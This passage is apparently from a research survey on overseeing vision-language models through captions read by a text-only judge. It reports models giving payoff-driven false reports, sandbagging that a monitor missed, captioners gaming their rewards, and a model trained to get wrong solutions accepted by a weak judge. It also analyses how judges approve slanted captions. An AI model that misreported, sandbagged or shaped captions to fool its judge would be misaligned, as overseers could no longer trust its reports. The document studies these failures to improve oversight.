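An overseer can also ask the model for one caption before it receives the question and another afterward. If the first caption mentions a fork and the second a spoon, the judge can see a contradiction that wouldn't be visible from one caption alone. If the first mentions no cutlery, the model can add any cutlery to the second without contradicting itself. The software that runs the exchange has to enforce this order, because a question the model has already received could still influence its caption even if it is asked to ignore it.

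A single call can partly correct the slant when it comes from external text. GPT-5.1 reached 73.5 per cent when its prompt told it to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately before answering, about 11 points below S2VA but far above the 7.9 per cent it reached with the Joint prompt.

### Captions written to fit an answer

A model that answers a question before describing the image may fit the description to its answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies explanations written after the model answers, which a reader without the image uses to decide whether to believe the answer. In one example, a model asked what time of day a photograph shows answers noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The correct answer is afternoon. The explanation never gives the time on the clock, and the detail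 about the shadows is false.

Older measures that look only at the text liked this explanation. It scored 0.98 out of 1 for supporting the answer, 1.00 for adding information and 0.88 for agreeing with common sense. He and colleagues propose two others. Visual Fidelity turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions and has another model check them against the image, which a text-only judge can't do. Contrastiveness needs no image. It first masks any mention of the answer options in the explanation $E$, then uses a language model to estimate how strongly the rest implies each option $h_j$, with $h_0$ the model's own answer:

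$$\text{Contrastiveness} = \frac{\Pr(E \text{ implies } h_0)}{\sum_j \Pr(E \text{ implies } h_j)}.$$

In the example, the explanation implies noon with probability 0.98 but also afternoon with probability 0.72, so the score is only 0.57. The measure is meant to detect when the decisive detail is missing, here the time on the clock, and a blind judge who knows the options could compute it. But it doesn't guard against invention. The score would have risen if the model had written that both hands of the clock point straight up, even if it had invented this detail.

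On A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, explanations of right answers scored on average 0.258 higher than explanations of wrong ones. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions, the difference was 0.101. VizWiz has open-ended questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Explanations of right and wrong answers scored the same on average there, partly because the benchmark's strict answer key marked some valid answers wrong.

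He and colleagues then asked people to judge the model's answers without seeing the images. For each condition and each of two question sets, 30 people gave 300 verdicts, with the option to say they were unsure. On A-OKVQA, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced mistaken belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. Showing either score alone reduced mistaken belief by only about 2 to 4 points. Computing the product requires a person or model to look at the image, so an overseer who has only text can't expect the full benefit.

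Relabelling the same number as general "AI confidence" made almost no difference, so participants seem to have followed the number while paying little attention to what it meant. Following it this way works only if the number is reliable.

None of this shows that answering first made the explanations worse, because the experiments don't compare them with explanations written before the answer. Cai and colleagues' experiment with sighted judges comes closer to that comparison. Their judges accepted about as many wrong answers with a justification written afterwards as with reasoning produced along with the answer, so the order hardly affected how persuasive the text was, though it could still affect how accurate the text is.

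Two other tests check whether a model's explanation matches what determined its answer. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) edits the visual feature that an explanation cites and asks the question again. For example, if a model said it was noon because the shadows were short, the test would lengthen the shadows. If the model still said noon, it was probably relying on something else. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) instead inserts a word into the prompt. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation has left out the cause of the change. In one of the paper's examples, a model chose a caption for an image and then said in its explanation that there was no image on the page to describe.

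The most direct test for captions would be to give a model each possible answer in turn as its own earlier reply, then ask it to describe the same photograph. A model that merely misreads the clock should make the same mistake whether the earlier reply was "noon" or "afternoon", so if its description of the hands changes with the reply, the answer is shaping the caption.

### Reports that follow a payoff

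To study self-serving reports, an experimenter has to give the model something to gain. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) did this with pictures that each show a red circle above an axis numbered 0 to 20. A vision-language model advises a client who can't see the picture and will move to exactly the number the model reports. The prompt states a simulated payment, which is highest when the client ends up at the circle in the control condition, and three units to one side of it in the main condition.

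This design distinguishes misreadings from false reports. A neutral question in a fresh conversation tests whether the model can read the position, and the control condition shows what it reports when accuracy is rewarded. In a parallel condition, the prompt states the position in words, so the model doesn't have to read it from the picture. The table shows how often four small open models read the picture correctly and how often they reported exactly the rewarded number, as percentages of 120 scenes.

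| Model | Read the position correctly | Paid number, position given in words | Paid number, position only in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63 | 16 | 5 |
| InternVL3 2B | 68 | 100 | 23 |

The result is clearest for the two Qwen models. Both reported the true position from the picture in all 120 scenes when the payoff rewarded accuracy, so the payoff must account for nearly all their false reports. Gemma and InternVL3 often misread the picture, and a misreading can look like a response to the payoff or hide one.

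The lower figures for pictures are not a sign of honesty. Of the 33 picture reports in which the smaller Qwen model missed the paid number, 20 gave the truth and the other 13 were wrong in other ways. When the prompt asked it to write down its reading before its report, it gave the paid number in 117 of 120 scenes. Telling it that the client wanted the true position increased its reports of the paid number from 87 scenes to 116.

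Asking for a description first therefore doesn't make the later answer honest, and in this case it made the false answer more exact. But the model described all 120 scenes correctly and wrote the true number next to the false one, so a client who got both would have noticed the discrepancy. When the model reported first and stated its reading afterwards, the reading was still right in 118 scenes, including 55 in which it had just given the client the paid number.

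That is slight evidence against the fear that models always bend a description to fit an answer they have given. But the payment depended only on the report, so the model lost nothing by writing an accurate reading. In text-only oversight, the caption persuades the judge, so a model that responds to payoffs would have a reason to change the caption too.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the payoff is worded. Hasani Balyani tried five wordings on the smaller Qwen model. With the position given in words, the model reported the number that earned the payoff in anywhere from 7 to all 120 scenes. It may be treating some wordings as an instruction to shift the number and others as background, so Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent.

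### Whether a deception label establishes intent

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) separates multimodal deception from hallucination in principle. Hallucination reflects a lack of ability, while a deceptive model interprets the image correctly and then misleads the user by choosing what to reveal, conceal, misattribute or fabricate. The survey warns that ordinary hallucinations and failures make deception hard to measure. It compares current work with the ape-language projects of the 1970s, which relied on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behaviour.

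OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Its test with charts removed counts only whether the model attempts an answer, so a model that fails to detect that the image is missing would get the same label as one that detects this and answers anyway. The system card describes GPT-5.2 as "more willing to hallucinate answers" in this test. The deception rates OpenAI reports for the test therefore measure misleading output rather than deception directly.

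OpenAI's figure for ordinary use is closer to the definition, because automated monitors compared the model's written reasoning with its reply. The listed categories include lying about what a tool returned, making up facts and sounding more certain than the reasoning was. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention leaving out an inconvenient detail. The card does not report how well raters agreed on these labels.

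A model's written reasoning can also fail to reflect what it does. In tests added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI looked at cases of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. In some of them, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, but it was still more likely to choose a wrong answer, and the monitor did not flag it. An output may therefore be slanted even if a monitor finds no plan to mislead in the reasoning.

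Another way to get labels is to fix the intent in advance. *Seeing Through Deception* (2025) contains 12,000 pairs of news images and captions, produced by simulating creators with a chosen influence and a plan for achieving it. The label is therefore known, but it describes the intent of a simulated news creator, not that of the model under test. The 14 vision-language models tested had trouble recognising misleading intent, and often relied on surface features such as polished style or whether the caption roughly matched the image. A text-only judge would have even less evidence because it could not see the image.

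| Test | What earns the label | Could an honest error earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charts removed | Attempting an answer | Yes, if the model takes the image to be present |
| OpenAI, ordinary use | Reply conflicts with written reasoning, according to a monitor | Less easily, but the monitor can err |
| Hasani Balyani, payoff for a false number | Reporting exactly the paid number | Rarely for models that read every scene correctly |
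| *Seeing Through Deception* | A plan assigned to a simulated creator | No, but the plan isn't the tested model's |

Hasani Balyani's labels need no human raters, because a program compares two numbers. The labels show that a payoff changed what a model reported about a picture it could read. That is probably more useful to an overseer than knowing whether the model had anything that could be called intent, since a wrong answer does the same damage either way.

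### How to measure strategic omission

These tests all examine false statements or answers given without evidence. No study seems to have measured strategic omission in captions written for a text-only judge. The payoff experiment could not measure it because a report consisting of a single number has no details to omit.

An experiment could start from photographs whose contents people have recorded, such as one of a boat with a black umbrella at the front and a blue one at the stern. The question is again whether the blue umbrella is under the black one. The experimenter tells the model to support the answer "no" in half of the runs and "yes" in the other half. The blue umbrella's position is evidence for "no" and against "yes", but the photograph is the same in every run, so the umbrella is always equally hard to make out.

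Using the model's own wrong answers would be more natural but less informative, because many of them would come from photographs it had misread. A model that didn't recognize the umbrella can't deliberately conceal it in a caption.

The experimenter also varies the reward. In one condition the prompt says that the model gains if a judge who can't see the image accepts the answer. In the other it gains nothing. Let $o_1$ be the share of captions that omit the umbrella's position when there is a reward and $o_0$ the share when there is none. The measure of strategic omission is

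$$S = [o_1(\text{hurts}) - o_1(\text{helps})] - [o_0(\text{hurts}) - o_0(\text{helps})].$$

Suppose that with a reward the model omits the position in 60 per cent of captions when that detail hurts and 20 per cent when it helps, and that the shares without a reward are 30 and 20 per cent. Then $S$ is 30 points. The 10-point difference without a reward is the effect of having an answer to support. The 20 per cent omitted when the detail would help reflects limited space or attention. With 200 captions in each of the four groups, the margin of error on $S$ would be about ±12 points, so detecting a small effect would require a much larger test.

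Before any of this, researchers should ask the model a neutral question in a separate conversation to check that it can locate the umbrella, and set aside photographs where it can't. As Hasani Balyani points out about a similar check, this shows what the model can read, not what it read on a particular occasion. Asking again after the model writes the caption would help, although a model with a reward at stake might repeat the caption's slant.

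Every caption should have the same minimum length, long enough to mention the umbrella. Two raters who don't know which condition a caption came from should mark whether it gives the umbrella's position, and the experimenter should report how often they agree. The raters should mark false positions separately, since a model may give a wrong position instead of leaving the umbrella out. Details that bear on neither answer, such as the colour of a rope, serve as a further control. If the model omits the rope's colour just as selectively, something other than a detail's usefulness explains the result.

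A text-only judge then receives the captions, or no caption in one condition. An omission matters for oversight if it raises the judge's false acceptance rate, but may not if the judge already treats it as suspicious. Running the judge both with and without an instruction to be suspicious of omissions would be worthwhile, because disclosure theory predicts that such suspicion removes much of the benefit of leaving things out.

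A positive $S$ would show that a reward for acceptance makes a model leave out details it is able to report, but not whether the model planned to do so. A value near zero from one prompt would be much weaker evidence, because the smaller Qwen model went from almost never following a payoff to always following it when only the wording changed. The experiment would need several wordings before the absence of an effect could be reassuring.

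## Training models on what a text-only reader can do with their captions

Hasani Balyani's payoffs existed only in a prompt. Training can make payoffs real. The model writes captions, a program scores them, and training makes captions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Several groups have tried rewarding a caption when a reader without the image can use it to answer a question correctly. This reward seems well suited to text-only oversight, but in their experiments the program has an answer key, which an overseer usually lacks.

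### One pass with the image and one without

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use the same model as writer and reader. In the first pass, the model gets the image and the question, and writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. In the second, it gets only the question and its own description, and answers again. If $c$ is the description, $q$ the question, $f(c,q)$ the second answer and $a^*$ the true answer, the description earns

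$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(c,q) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first answer earns a separate reward if it is correct. Suppose the image is the boat photograph and the blue umbrella is under the black one. A description that says so lets the second pass answer "yes" and earns a reward of 1, while one that covers only the brick walls leaves the second pass to guess.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question. Response $i$ gets the score

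$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Responses with a positive score become more likely and the others less likely. Only differences count, so if every description of an image earns the same reward, training has no reason to prefer one of them.

The published equations leave some doubt about what the second reward trains. The model writes the description in the first pass, but the equations apply the reward to the tokens of the second pass, which are the reader's reasoning and answer. If the code does the same, the reward mainly teaches the model to read descriptions and only indirectly affects how it writes them.

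The method requires few extra resources because it needs no second model and nobody has to describe the training images. Twenty training steps with a seven-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO.

### Who reads the caption and who knows the question

*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement. The model writes a caption, reasons and answers, and then its own language component tries to answer from the caption alone. If the language component answers correctly, the caption earns a tenth of the reward the model gets for a right answer.

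In both methods, the model has the question in view when it writes the caption. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, keep the two apart. Their captioner gets the image and an instruction to describe it, and never sees the questions. A separate text-only model then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption. The options appear in a new random order each time, because the reader tends to favour certain positions. The reward is the reader's average accuracy over $N$ draws from the image's questions:

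$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(c, q_k) = a^*_k\bigr].$$

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends this to video and adds smaller rewards for well-formed timestamps and for staying within a length limit. All four methods use GRPO.

| Method | Model in training | Training data | Reader | Does the caption writer see the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, MiMo-VL 7B | 47,000 questions | The same model | Yes |
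| Visionary-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 272,600 questions | The model's language component | Yes |
| CapRL | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 75,000 images with questions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No |
| CapRL++ | Qwen2.5-VL 3B for images, Qwen3-VL 4B for video | About 100,000 image and 20,000 video items | A separate text-only model | No |

The first two methods take their questions and answers from existing datasets. For CapRL, a much larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions with answers for each image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then attempted each question several times, with and without the image, and Xing and colleagues kept those it usually got right with the image and wrong without it.

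The "true answers" in CapRL are therefore one model's reading of the image, checked by a smaller model from the same family. If both read a chart's legend backwards, the reward teaches the captioner to do the same. The check also limits what the captioner can learn. The captioner starts out as the same 3B model that does the checking, so the questions that pass are mostly about details it could already make out. Training then teaches it to write those details down, which is useful because *CaptionQA* found that models see much more than their captions report.

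### How much the reward adds

*Visionary-R1* contains the clearest test, because it adds the caption and the caption reward one at a time. The model trained on questions about charts for the two mathematics benchmarks, MathVista and MathVision, and on questions about everyday photographs for the two general ones, MMStar and MMBench. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
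|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Reward for right answers | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| The same, with a caption before the reasoning | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| The same, with a reward for the caption | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Requiring the model to write a caption first added 2.7 to 6.2 points, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5, so writing the caption first accounted for more than half of the improvement on every benchmark. With the full training data, the complete method raised the MathVista score from 61.5 to 69.4 per cent and the MMStar score from 52.4 to 66.5 per cent. Rewarding only correct answers barely helped on either benchmark.

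One of the paper's examples shows the caption reward at its best. The model is given a stem-and-leaf plot of boxes per shipment and asked how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. Without the caption reward, its caption explains how such plots work but gives none of the numbers. With the reward, the caption correctly lists all eleven values, from 19 to 68, so anyone reading it can see that 56 is missing and the answer is zero.

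Li and colleagues compare their method with training on right answers alone, using the same 47,000 questions. Their method raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 47.1 to 48.8 per cent for the 3B model, from 50.7 to 52.2 for the 7B model and from 46.0 to 49.5 for MiMo-VL. Nearly half of the MiMo-VL gain came from one benchmark, on estimating numbers and quantities. If the comparison models did not have to describe the image before answering, part of these gains may come from that requirement, as in *Visionary-R1*.

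CapRL trains only a captioner, which is tested by having a text-only model answer benchmark questions from its captions. Average accuracy over eleven benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 48.3 per cent, the same as with captions from the 72B model. Accuracy rose most on infographics, from 40.2 to 64.8 per cent, and by only three points on the college-level questions of MMMU. These results show that training achieved its aim, but they are not an independent check of the captions, because the test is close to the training reward and the text-only models used in both are versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

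### A caption that only gives the count

Suppose a photograph shows seven boats in a harbour, four at the left quay and three at the right, and the nearest boat has a red sail. The question is how many boats there are, and the model writes the caption "7". The reader answers "7" and the caption earns full reward, even though it doesn't describe the boats.

This is answer leakage. The model still has to get the number right, so the reward encourages correct counting. But a judge who gets the answer "7" and the caption "7" can't check whether the count is right.

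Adding two more questions, one about which quay has more boats and one about the colour of the nearest sail, reduces what the model gains from the leak. The table applies to a reader that relies only on the caption and declines to answer when the caption doesn't contain the answer.

| Caption | Reward from the count alone | Reward from all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| "7" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Four boats on the left, three on the right, a red sail | 1 | 1 |
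| Two boats on the left, five on the right, a red sail | 1 | 2/3 |
| Four on the left, three on the right, a red sail, and a dog that isn't there | 1 | 1 |
| Three on the left, three on the right, a red sail | 0 | 1/3 |

Hiding the questions from the captioner has a stronger effect than adding questions. If the captioner could see that a question asked for a count, it could write only "7". In a smaller CapRL experiment with 20,000 images, one hidden question per image raised average accuracy from 40.6 to 48.0 per cent, and two or three raised it to 48.5. Even a single hidden question is effective because the caption has to cover all the questions that might be asked.

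However, training does not penalize the invented dog, because no question is about it. It also does not penalize leaving out the name painted on a boat if no question is about the name. Adding questions reduces such gaps, but a photograph contains far more details than anyone will ask about, and a model that writes the questions may consistently overlook the same kinds of detail.

The reward also encourages guessing about details that the questions do cover. Suppose the captioner assigns a 40 per cent probability to a distant flag being Danish. If it writes "a Danish flag" and a question asks about the flag's country, the expected reward is 0.4. If it leaves the country out, the reader declines to answer and the reward is 0. Even if the reader picks one of four options at random, the expected reward is only 0.25. A captioner trained this way therefore earns the most reward by stating doubtful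 details as facts, at least while the caption has space.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and declining costs nothing, stating a detail that is right with probability $g$ pays only when

$$g - (1-g)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad g > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of $L = 3$, the captioner should mention the flag only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. None of the four methods includes such a penalty. Xing and colleagues give their reader examples with the option "Can not answer based on the caption", but choosing it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

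### How captioners gamed the reward

*Visionary-R1* reports the most direct case of leakage. GRPO normally includes a fixed-weight penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Xia and colleagues set this weight low, the model put a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. At the usual, higher weight, its output grew very long after about 700 steps and became meaningless. Starting with a high weight and gradually lowering it avoided both problems, and MathVista accuracy was 64.6 per cent instead of about 61.

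Xia and colleagues also instruct the reader to look for leaks. If a caption contains an answer, an explanation or words such as "therefore", the reader must reply "Hacking Sample", which doesn't match the true answer, so the caption gets no reward. They don't report results without this instruction for comparison. It should catch "so the answer is 7" but not "there are seven boats", an ordinary description that also gives away the answer. For a counting question like this, the instruction would need to require the boats' positions as well as their number.

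Captioners that don't know the questions in advance may try to describe everything. Yang and colleagues found that without a reward for brevity, their video captions kept growing until more than 30 per cent were cut off at the length limit. Much of the extra text was redundant. They added a length reward that stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. Caption length then stabilised, and scores on the video benchmarks were similar.

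*CapRL* also reports an experiment on "leaking" data, but there the word refers to questions that a model can answer without the image. On these questions, a caption can earn a reward whatever it says. Training on 20,000 leaking examples gave an average score 1.1 points lower than training on filtered ones. The loss is small, partly because the strict filter discards many questions that leak only a little. *Visionary-R1* uses its datasets without filtering, so some of its caption rewards probably went to captions that the reader didn't need.

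### Whether the captions became more faithful

Li and colleagues call a description faithful if the right answer follows from it. This definition is too broad, because judging faithfulness requires comparing the description with the image. The harbour caption "two on the left, five on the right" fits the definition because it gives the correct total of seven, even though it is false.

*CapRL++* comes closest to making one. The next table gives the precision and coverage percentages before and after training. Each benchmark's automatic checker counts claims and details instead of objects.

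| Benchmark | Precision before | Precision after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (images) | 79.3 | 80.5 | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| Dream-1K (video) | 89.4 | 82.3 | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| CaReBench, actions (video) | 81.5 | 70.5 | 23.9 | 40.6 |
| CaReBench, objects (video) | 80.3 | 70.6 | 29.9 | 54.8 |

Coverage rose sharply everywhere. Precision barely changed on images and fell by 7 to 11 points on video, as one would expect from a reward that treats a wrong detail the same as a missing one. If the number of correct claims grew in proportion to coverage, the Dream-1K captions contained about two and a half times as many unsupported claims after training as before.

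Some of those claims may be true. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to references that omit valid details, but acknowledge that the longer captions also contain more small errors and occasional hallucinations. They had already made the Dream-1K references more detailed and told the checker to be lenient about plausible extra details, so gaps in the references may not explain the whole drop.

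Indirect evidence suggests that most of the added detail is real. Xing and colleagues used their captioner to describe large image collections, then trained new vision-language models on the captioned images. For one collection, these models averaged 59.9 per cent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 57.1 per cent for models trained on the same images with their original captions. Mostly invented captions would hardly have helped. But errors scattered through a million captions might do little harm in training, and just one can still mislead a judge who relies on that caption to assess an answer.

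Even a caption that *CapRL* presents as comprehensive and accurate can contain such an error. The caption describes an infographic about ten Olympic athletes. It introduces three athletes at the top, then says the bottom section lists ten but names only seven. The ten presumably include the three at the top. A reader asked how many athletes the infographic features would answer "ten", and the caption would earn its reward even if the bottom section lists only seven.

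The evidence on Vision-SR1 is weaker. Li and colleagues measure a "language shortcut rate", the share of all questions that the model answers correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash can't get the answer from the model's description. For the 7B model, they report an average of 9.8 per cent with the caption reward and 10.1 without. The figures for the seven benchmarks average 8.7 per cent in both cases, and the reported averages may differ because they give some benchmarks more weight. The rate would also fall if the descriptions gave away the answer more often.

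They also find that the trained model pays more attention to the image in its early and late layers. But they compare it with the model before any training, so the change could come from the reward for right answers.

### When approval replaces the true answer

These methods can penalize a false description because the program knows the true answer. An overseer without that knowledge could reward only what a judge approves. In the earlier notation, with 1 for acceptance, the two rewards are

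$$r_{\text{true}} = \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(c,q) = a^*(x,q)\bigr], \qquad r_{\text{approval}} = J(q,a,c).$$

The image $x$ affects only the first reward, through the true answer. The indistinguishability argument therefore implies that a model could earn the highest possible approval without using the image.

In the harbour example, the caption that puts three boats on each side fails the counting question when the program has seven as the correct answer. When the reward is based on approval, that caption gets the same reward as the accurate one, as long as the model also answers "6".

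A model might answer 100 questions and get 70 right, with captions that support those answers. In 20 of the 30 wrong cases, the caption repeats the mistake. In the other 10, the caption is accurate and contradicts the answer. A judge that checks whether the caption and answer agree accepts 90 answers, including 20 of the 30 wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate is 67 per cent.

The judge rejects only the 10 answers that contradict their captions, so training will push the model to remove those contradictions. The model can correct the answers or rewrite the captions to match them, and both earn the same reward. If it rewrites the captions, the judge accepts all 100 answers and its false acceptance rate is 100 per cent, while the model is no more accurate than before. Correcting the 10 answers would make the model more accurate, but the judge would still accept the other 20 wrong ones.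 If the reward is based on the true answers instead, the 10 accurate captions already earn it, and training pushes the model to change the 20 false captions and the 30 wrong answers.

Vision-SR1, Visionary-R1, CapRL and CapRL++ don't test this case. Adhikari and Lapata trained models to copy a judge's explanations, but they didn't reward captions for persuading the judge. The trained judges in the pixel games learned from true labels.

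The nearest experiment with captions is in *CapRL*, where Xing and colleagues trained two captioners on scores from judges that could see the image. Both captioners learned to exploit their judge. One judge gave higher scores to short captions, and its captioner's output shrank to just ":description". The other gave higher scores to long captions, and one that it rewarded, about a chart of survey results, ends with praise for its own "precision and thoroughness". When a text-only reader answered questions from the captions, its accuracy was 38.4 per cent with the first captioner and 42.5 with the second, compared with 39.9 before training and 48.3 after training with CapRL's reward.

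The second captioner did improve a little, and Yang and colleagues found a similar gain on video, where training on a sighted judge's scores raised the average from 41.2 to 44.7 per cent. Training on approval can make captions somewhat more informative even when the model exploits the judge. But those captioners weren't writing to support an answer, and their judges could have compared every caption with the image. A text-only judge can't make that comparison and would probably be easier to exploit.

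Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it only for convincing a weaker judge. The model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, even though the judge could see the whole problem. A similar experiment with captions would take two copies of the same model, reward one for approval and the other for correct answers, and have people check the captions that accompany wrong answers against the images.

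An overseer might still benefit from a captioner trained on true answers. The developer could train it with hidden questions on images whose contents are known, then stop training so that no judge's approval shapes its later captions. For a new image, a text-only reader would answer the question from the caption, and the overseer would accept the model's answer only if the two answers matched.

The figures for Vision-SR1 give a rough estimate of how often this rule would reject right answers. The 7B model answered 52.2 per cent of the benchmark questions correctly. On 8.7 per cent of all the questions, it was right but Gemini couldn't get the answer from the description. The overseer would therefore reject about one right answer in six. With a weaker reader it would probably reject more, since Gemini can answer some of these questions without any description. Li and colleagues don't report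 how often the reader reaches the same wrong answer as the model, which is needed to calculate the false acceptance rate.
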